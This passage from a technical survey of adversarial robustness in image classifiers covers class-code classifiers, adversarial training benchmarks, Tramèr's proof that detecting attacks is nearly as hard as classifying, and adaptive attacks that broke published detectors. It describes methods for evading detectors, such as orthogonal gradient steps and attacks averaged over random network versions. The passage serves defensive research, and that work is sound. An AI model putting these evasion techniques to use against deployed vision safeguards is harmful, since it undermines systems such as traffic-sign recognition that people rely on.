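| Codewords updated during training | 90.3% | 40.8% | 3.2% |
| New network trained on the finished codewords | 84.3% | 21.9% | 14.5% |

The second row is a control, pretraining without a code, and it does almost nothing against PGD. The learned codes add at most 14.5 points. On Fashion-MNIST the third version reached 35.1% under PGD, against 7.8% for the ordinary network. On traffic signs it reached 13.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered signs was only 57.9%, against 92% for the ordinary network.

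Chou and Chen did not design an attack for the code, and they give neither the budget nor the number of steps for the two standard attacks they ran. Given what happened to the 2019 classifier, even 14.5% is probably too high. They also state that their codes outperform hand-made and random ones, but they report no results for either kind, so the benefit of learning a code over choosing one is unknown.

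None of the three versions can reject an image. Their codewords are averages of raw outputs, not strings of bits, so a detector couldn't require an exact match. It would have to reject images whose similarity to the nearest codeword is too low. That similarity has a gradient, so an attacker could raise it directly.

### One network per bit

The 26.4% reached with separate networks could come partly from the code and partly from simply having 16 networks. To separate the two effects, Philippon and Gagné trained 16 ordinary ten-class networks of much the same design and added up their probabilities. This ensemble was more accurate on unaltered images, at 90.9% against 85.8% for the coded networks, but its accuracy under attack was almost zero. Giving each network a different split of the classes therefore accounts for nearly all the gain. This comparison is the clearest evidence that a code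 itself adds some robustness.

The gain was smaller on Fashion-MNIST. At a budget of 0.06, the 16-bit classifier kept 29.0% and the ensemble of 16 ordinary networks kept 10.5%.

The ensemble of 16 ordinary networks also shows why Philippon and Gagné needed several variants of their 200-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, one variant left the ensemble with an apparent accuracy of 61.3%, while others brought it to about zero. When Philippon and Gagné raised the budget to 0.08, every coded classifier fell to roughly 0%, so the attacks were not obviously stuck. However, all of these attacks were untargeted, and aiming at each wrong class in turn, as Tramèr and colleagues had done, might lower the 26.4%.

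### Training each bit on its own attacks

Adversarial training usually attacks the whole classifier and trains on the resulting images, and Song and colleagues combined it with a code this way. Philippon and Gagné think this wastes much of the training. If the closest codewords differ in eight bits, an attacker needs to fool only about four of the 16 networks. The other networks then train on images altered to fool those four, and learn little about their own weaknesses.

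They instead ran a separate PGD attack on every bit and trained each network on the images made to fool it. The next table compares the results with those of two networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. All rows are for CIFAR-10. The coded classifiers and the ensemble faced PGD variants at a budget of 0.031, and the two leaderboard networks faced AutoAttack at 8/255, which is almost the same.

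| Classifier | Attacked images in training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks | None | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | None | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | Aimed at the whole classifier, 5 steps | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | Aimed at each bit, 2 steps | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | Aimed at each bit, 5 steps | 75.2% | 44.2% |
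| Network from Mądry and colleagues | Aimed at the network | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best network on RobustBench | Aimed at the network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Attacking each bit separately beat attacking the whole classifier by five to ten points. More steps against the whole classifier didn't close the gap, as accuracy with ten steps was 34.8%.

Yet a code, 16 networks and a separate attack on each one together only match a single network from 2018, which is 12 points more accurate on unaltered images. Network size does not fully explain this, since the leaderboard also lists an 18-layer network, trained with a fast form of adversarial training from 2020, that gets 83.3% on unaltered images and 43.2% under AutoAttack.

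Philippon and Gagné didn't train a single ordinary network of their own design on attacked images, so we don't know how much the code adds to adversarial training. Adversarially training each bit added 15 to 18 points, whereas ordinary adversarial training adds more than 40 to an unprotected network. The gains from the code and from adversarial training evidently aren't additive, perhaps because they overlap or because the small networks used for each bit can't learn much more.

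### The current best

The network at the top of RobustBench is very wide and was trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as real ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. It leads the 2018 network by nearly 30 points and is also more accurate on unaltered images.

Leaderboard figures for unusual designs need care, as the second entry shows. It is the top network with an added step that removes small variations in the hidden layers. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that used BPDA to get around the added step reduced this to 73.1%. Further down the leaderboard, a network with an unusual final block fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when the attacker also used adversarial images generated against the ordinary network it was based on.

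In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher figure, 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a randomised network that wasn't trained on attacked images. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with each gradient averaged over 20 random draws. The best earlier randomised defence had scored 71.3% under it. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, and the two entries that fell show how much an attack built for one design can matter. Still, the method uses no class code, so its result widens the gap that coded classifiers would have to close.

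### What rejection adds

Evading an exact-match detector is harder than these accuracies suggest. Suppose an attack on a 16-bit code must flip eight bits, and each flip succeeds on 80% of images independently of the others. All eight flips succeed on only 17% of images, while at least five, enough to make the wrong codeword the nearest, succeed on 94%. One resisting bit is enough for the detector to catch the attack, while a classifier that picks the nearest codeword needs at least four. Robustly trained bits could therefore help a detector more than a classifier. Philippon and Gagné did not test this, and the benefit would be smaller if bits tend to fail together.

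Fentham and colleagues did test rejection with separate networks, though without adversarial training of the bits. Their classifier has 16 networks, one per bit, and takes its codewords from the Reed-Muller family of error-correcting codes. Any two codewords differ in at least eight bits, so the classifier can correct up to three errors before rejecting. They compared it with a group of 16 ordinary networks that rejects an image unless enough of them agree.

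They also included confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which uses a single network. During training, the further an attack has moved an image, the closer the target output gets to equal probabilities for all classes. The network then rejects any image whose top class probability is too low.

The attacker trained an ordinary substitute model on MNIST and ran PGD on it, without using the code. The last three columns give the error rate, which is the share of attacked images that the system accepted with a wrong label.

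| System | Unaltered images rejected | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, exact match | 3.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| Code, up to three bits corrected | 0.3% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 87.1% |
| 16 ordinary networks, unanimous | 2.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 92.5% |
| Calibrated adversarial training, confidence of at least 0.3 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact-match code and the unanimous ensemble reject similar shares of good images, but the code makes about half as many errors as the ensemble at the largest budget and a fifth as many at a budget of 0.1. Exact matching also does much better than error correction, as expected from the arithmetic.

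But 43.5% is a very bad result for a detector. For each of those images, 16 separately trained networks together output the complete codeword of a wrong digit. A random string would match a wrong digit's codeword about once in 7,300 tries. The attacker had neither the code nor any of the 16 networks, so this is the best evidence so far that an ordinary attack can move an image all the way to another class's codeword without access to the code.

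Separate networks trained on the same digits evidently also make mistakes on the same unaltered images. In another run with 16 networks, 3.9% of the unaltered digits failed to match the right codeword exactly. If the networks' mistakes were independent, allowing one wrong bit would have left about 0.08% unmatched, but it left 2.2%. Pictures of clothing, which belong to no digit, matched a digit's codeword exactly 6.0% of the time, compared with 0.015% by chance. With a 32-bit code, 1.0% still matched, and that code rejected 14.7% of the unaltered digits.

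Fentham and colleagues also attacked the code directly, replacing the table lookup with a small neural network so that gradients could pass through. At a budget of 0.3, the exact-match error rate was about 41%, slightly lower than for the images from the substitute model. An attacker with full access should do better than one without, so the direct attack was probably weak. An attack that pushes up the worst-matching bit might raise the error rate much more.

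Calibrated adversarial training rejected every attacked image at all three budgets and almost no good ones. However, the PGD attack has no term that rewards a confident wrong answer, so it does not optimize for passing the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' attack on coded classifiers reached whatever confidence they chose, and a fair comparison would need a similar attack on calibrated adversarial training. Even so, under the same attacks, one adversarially trained network that could reject inputs did better than 16 networks with a code.

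The most recent test on larger pictures is by Görnhardt and colleagues, who moved their inconsistency alarm from street scenes to a system that finds objects in photographs. Across all their attacks and two kinds of noise, the simplest version of the alarm had a ranking score of 63.3%, and the version that allows for the network's normal errors scored 74.4%. The best alarm that used a single pass of an ordinary network scored 61.2%. The 74.4% version was better at detecting attacks that added false objects (94.7%) than attacks that hid real ones (70.6%), although hidden objects are more dangerous for a car. It did no better than guessing on images with plain random noise.

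## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any detector that withstands changes to an image up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half that size. The resulting classifier is far too slow to run, so good detectors may still be possible. But most of the published detector claims that Tramèr checked would imply classifiers that look implausibly robust.

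The proof covers all adversarial examples that exist, even those nobody can find. It doesn't rule out a detector whose adversarial examples are too hard to find, and cryptographers have built an artificial task where this happens.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an image up to a distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

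The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the new classifier gives the same label as the original classifier. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust up to ε on a photograph of a ship, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most ε/2. The classifier will still answer "ship", for these reasons:

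1. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, its label must be "ship", because the photograph is within ε of the original.
2. If the detector rejects it, the search will find something, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered photograph and the detector accepts the original.
3. The search might find some other image first. That image is at most ε/2 from the altered photograph, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so it is at most ε from the original. Since the detector accepts it, its label must also be "ship".

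We can picture this as a circle of radius ε around the original photograph. The detector labels every point inside it "ship" or rejects it. The altered photograph is at most ε/2 from the original, so a circle of radius ε/2 around it contains the original and lies within the larger circle.

The same argument explains why a code that can detect six wrong bits can correct three. But Tramèr's classifier measures distance between images, while nearest-codeword decoding measures it between output strings. For the altered ship with the invalid string 11000, Tramèr's classifier would look for a slightly different image with a valid string instead of choosing the nearest row. Nearest-codeword decoding is fast but has no such guarantee, because a tiny change to an image can flip many bits.

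A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of the input for an image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. Suppose an altered image of a ship, at distance ε from the original, passed as a truck. Then the classifier would label every image within ε/2 of it "truck", including the one halfway back to the original. But that halfway image is only ε/2 from the original, so the classifier would not be robust there. The detector also rejects any unaltered image that is within ε/2 of an image with a different label, so its accuracy on unaltered images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

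### What does "too slow" leave open?

For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, the classifier has to search within 4/255. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine settings in that range, giving up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search would be faster, but it could miss the accepted images, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

Detection could therefore still be much easier in practice if unlimited computing time makes more robust classifiers possible. Tramèr doubts that it does for natural images. The classifier learns from the same training data as the detector and uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, so computing power doesn't seem to be the limit. For one simplified task, researchers have proved that robustness requires more data however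 much computation is available. This doesn't prove that extra computation can't help with photographs, and Tramèr presents the result as a plausibility check.

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within the budget can succeed, fit the result closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that budget, 8/255, counting rejections of altered images as successes.

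### Most published claims fail the check

Tramèr collected the claims made for 14 detectors and compared each with the accuracy of a leading robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, Tramèr subtracted the rates of false rejections, missed attacks and ordinary misclassifications from 100%. This can understate a detector's claimed performance, because one image may count towards more than one kind of error.

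The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than the one Tramèr used for comparison. The table shows five of the claims, for detectors by Raghuram, Miller, Lee, Li and Roth, each with colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Accuracy its claim implies at half the budget | Accuracy of the robust classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
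| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The MNIST claim can't be right, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one digit for another. The claims by Lee and Li would still be records today, since the top network on RobustBench has 73.7% accuracy under attack at the smaller perturbation budget of 8/255.

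Tramèr describes all 12 implied classifiers as far better than any known, but for three of them the margin is seven points or less. Most of the other margins are too large to be small measurement errors. They arise mainly because most of these papers tested only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

### Checking the key-based network

The same check works for the key-based network from Zhao and colleagues, but only on their FGSM tests, because they give no budget for the other attacks. Their detection rate counts correct classifications as successes, as the check requires. At a budget of 0.3, the detector missed 0.69% of altered digits and rejected or mislabelled 1.38% of unaltered ones. If these errors all fell on different images, the claimed robust accuracy would be about 98%. That implies a classifier with about 98% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.15.

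This claim isn't suspicious, because Tramèr's comparison classifier for MNIST keeps 94% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.25, and therefore at least 94% at 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 98% detector would have been very surprising, since the best classifier of 2021 trained without extra data kept about 79% accuracy at half that budget.

But passing the check is only weak evidence that the claim is true. The check uses FGSM images made on another network in place of the worst possible attack. When Fentham and colleagues ran PGD against a similar exact-match code at the same budget of 0.3, 43.5% of the attacked digits were accepted with a wrong label.

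### Ten detectors from 2017

The main evidence against such claims comes from attacks on the detectors. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network to recognize altered images, some used statistical tests, and some blurred the image or added randomness to the network.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their papers had reported, even against an attack not designed to evade them. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

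One detector measured how typical the classifier's last hidden layer activations were for the class it predicted, and rejected images with atypical activations. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical than the original photographs.

Carlini and Wagner judged all but one of the detectors they tested "completely broken". The exception runs the network many times with random units switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Their first adaptive attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then attacked several random versions of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. The average L2 change to the CIFAR-10 images rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but was still invisible.

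The attack produced images that work on many versions of a network, so they also transferred well. On MNIST, 90% fooled a separately trained network with the same defence. To fool a detector whose class code is secret, an image also has to work on many possible networks, so hiding the code may likewise force an attacker to make larger changes to the image.

### Working on one goal at a time

The usual adaptive attack on a separate detector adds a loss for the label to λ times a loss for the detection score. Bryniarski and colleagues explain why this often fails. The attack may use much of its perturbation budget to push the detection score far below the threshold while the classifier still predicts the correct label, which they call perturbation waste. The best λ can also change during the attack, so no single value may work throughout.

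Their simplest remedy, like Carlini's attack on the honeypot defence, works on only one goal at a time: the label until it is wrong, then the detection score. The steps can still undo each other if the two gradients point in opposite directions. The orthogonal version therefore removes from each step the part that affects the other goal. If a is the direction that helps most with the current goal and b is the direction that helps most with the other, the step is

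a − ( (a · b) / ‖b‖² ) b

For example, let a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a step along a would undo progress on the other goal. The formula gives (2, 2), which still helps with the current goal and, to a first approximation, doesn't affect the other.

They reported how often targeted attacks succeeded at fixed false rejection rates. Besides the honeypot defence, they broke three detectors that had no previously published break. One, by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's hidden layers. Another, by Tian and colleagues, compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that receives a transformed version of the image. The third, by Liu and colleagues, looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from detecting hidden messages in images.

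| Detector | Attack success in its own paper (budget 0.01) | New attack, 5% of unaltered images rejected (0.01) | New attack, 50% rejected (0.01) | New attack, 5% rejected (0.031) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperl (CIFAR-10) | at most 13% | 83.0% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Tian (CIFAR-10) | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Liu (ImageNet) | 3% | 98.8% | 54.0% | 100% |

Even when the detectors rejected half of all good images, which would make a system useless, they stopped only about a quarter to a little over half of the attacks at the smaller perturbation budget. The result for Liu's detector is slightly less certain because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced its original classifier with a small neural network when they rebuilt it.

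An exact-match class code has no separate detector, but the attacker still has several goals, one for each bit. The worst-bit attack from Zhang and colleagues is similar to the simpler of these two methods because it always works on the bit that fits the target class worst.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

The obvious response is to train detectors on attacks like these. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker alters images to evade the detector and the defender updates the detector to catch the altered images.

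In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a version of this idea in November. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images altered to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of unaltered images. They also directly attacked four older kinds of detector, including one that rejects answers with low softmax confidence.

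At a budget of 8/255, 97% to 100% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the older detectors, compared with 51% to 58% for the verifier. Without training on adaptive attacks, 99.8% got past the verifier on CIFAR-10, so that training accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

This is a real gain, but a small one compared with what robust classifiers achieve. Adding up the errors as Tramèr does gives the CIFAR-10 system a robust accuracy of about 30%. A single network of the same depth, trained on attacked images, has a robust accuracy of about 43% under AutoAttack without rejecting any inputs, though it is roughly ten points less accurate on unaltered images. The 30% is probably too high, because each attack aimed at one chosen class and an attacker who would accept any mistake has more options.

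The verifier did much worse against an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, which got past it 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes this as a general weakness of adversarial training, whose protection against one kind of change doesn't carry over to another. But part of the drop may be due to the larger budget, since changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74.

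The attack that produced the training images was also designed to imitate the target class's "activation signature", the pattern of hidden activity typical of that class. Without this step, the verifier was less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but harder to evade, with 51.1% of attacks getting past it instead of 57.2%.

### Detectors outside the proof

Tramèr's proof covers detectors that evaluate one image at a time, under a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two images is never more than the distance through a third. The proof doesn't cover two kinds of detector, but adaptive attacks are still a problem for them.

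The third step of the proof fails for detectors that look for adversarial patches, which are small areas that the attacker can fill with anything. A patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are both small changes, but a single patch covering both would fill almost the whole picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences against patches. Defences with complex or random components did relatively well, partly because it is hard to compute useful gradients through them, so stronger attacks might narrow the difference.

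Other detectors watch for a series of similar queries, such as HopSkipJump would send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS still produced adversarial examples against its detector, but only by adding a lot of noise. Such detectors are useful, but only against query attacks.

### Signatures that nobody can forge

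Much of cryptography could be broken in principle but is safe because breaking it would take too long. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can have the same kind of security. Their construction uses digital signatures, which the owner of a secret key creates and anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, forging a signature for a new message should be computationally infeasible.

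One construction starts with any classification task and any classifier that is easy to fool. It changes the task so that every input has three parts: the original data x, a short signature of x, and the public key needed to check the signature. Each example has its own key pair, and the secret key isn't part of the input. The public key is written in an error-correcting code, so the new classifier can recover it even if many of its bits are wrong. The new classifier then checks the signature, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise runs the old classifier on x.

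The attacker may change a limited number of bits anywhere in the input, and has three options:

- Change only the signature. This leaves x as it was, so the label can't change.
- Change x. The old signature is then invalid, and the attacker can't make a new one without the secret key.
- Replace the public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows. The error-correcting code makes this too expensive, because the classifier will recover the original key unless the attacker changes a large share of its bits.

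As an invented example, suppose the signature has 500 bits, the encoded key survives 1,000 wrong bits, and changing 50 bits of x is enough to fool the old classifier. An attacker with unlimited computing time could change those 50 bits and try every possible signature until one passed, changing at most 550 bits in total. Adversarial examples therefore exist well within a budget of 1,000 bits, but an attacker with an ordinary computer will not find them.

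This doesn't contradict Tramèr, whose definition of robustness counts every adversarial example that exists. The signature-checking detector isn't robust by that definition, so it doesn't imply a robust classifier.

The construction depends on the classifier being able to reject inputs, but Garg and colleagues also built a two-class task in which the classifier always has to answer. Each input contains many copies of the signature, so the attacker can't change them all. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can make the classifier no better than random guessing. Unlike the first construction, this one can't be added to an existing task.

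They also proved, conversely, that if attackers with limited computing power do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, there must be a way to generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient program can solve. Any defence that relies on attackers' limited computing power therefore needs a problem that is hard to compute.

Hard computations can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) describes a task in which the two classes are random strings and strings that only look random. Someone with a secret key can tell them apart quickly, even after an attacker has altered them, but no efficient method that learns only from examples can do noticeably better than guessing.

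### Why photographs have no such signature

The signatures of a key-based network have little in common with digital signatures. The network produces a signature for any image it receives, altered or not. Someone else creates a digital signature before the attack, and changing a single bit of the data invalidates it. The pseudorandom classifier from Zhu and colleagues uses real cryptography and is meant to rely on what attackers "CANNOT do", but its hash step scrambles images without checking whether they have been altered.

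An ordinary photograph contains nothing like a digital signature to prove that nobody has altered it. Thousands of slightly different pictures are equally valid photographs of the same ship. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers.

A camera could add a signature to each picture, but the construction would not carry over directly because its security depends on counting changes to the key as part of the attacker's budget. In an image file, the key would be invisible data that an attacker could replace without changing how the picture looks. A system could accept only keys from cameras it trusts, but it would then have to reject every other picture. It would also verify only where a picture came from, so a trusted camera's photo of a stop sign with a misleading sticker on it would still have a valid signature.
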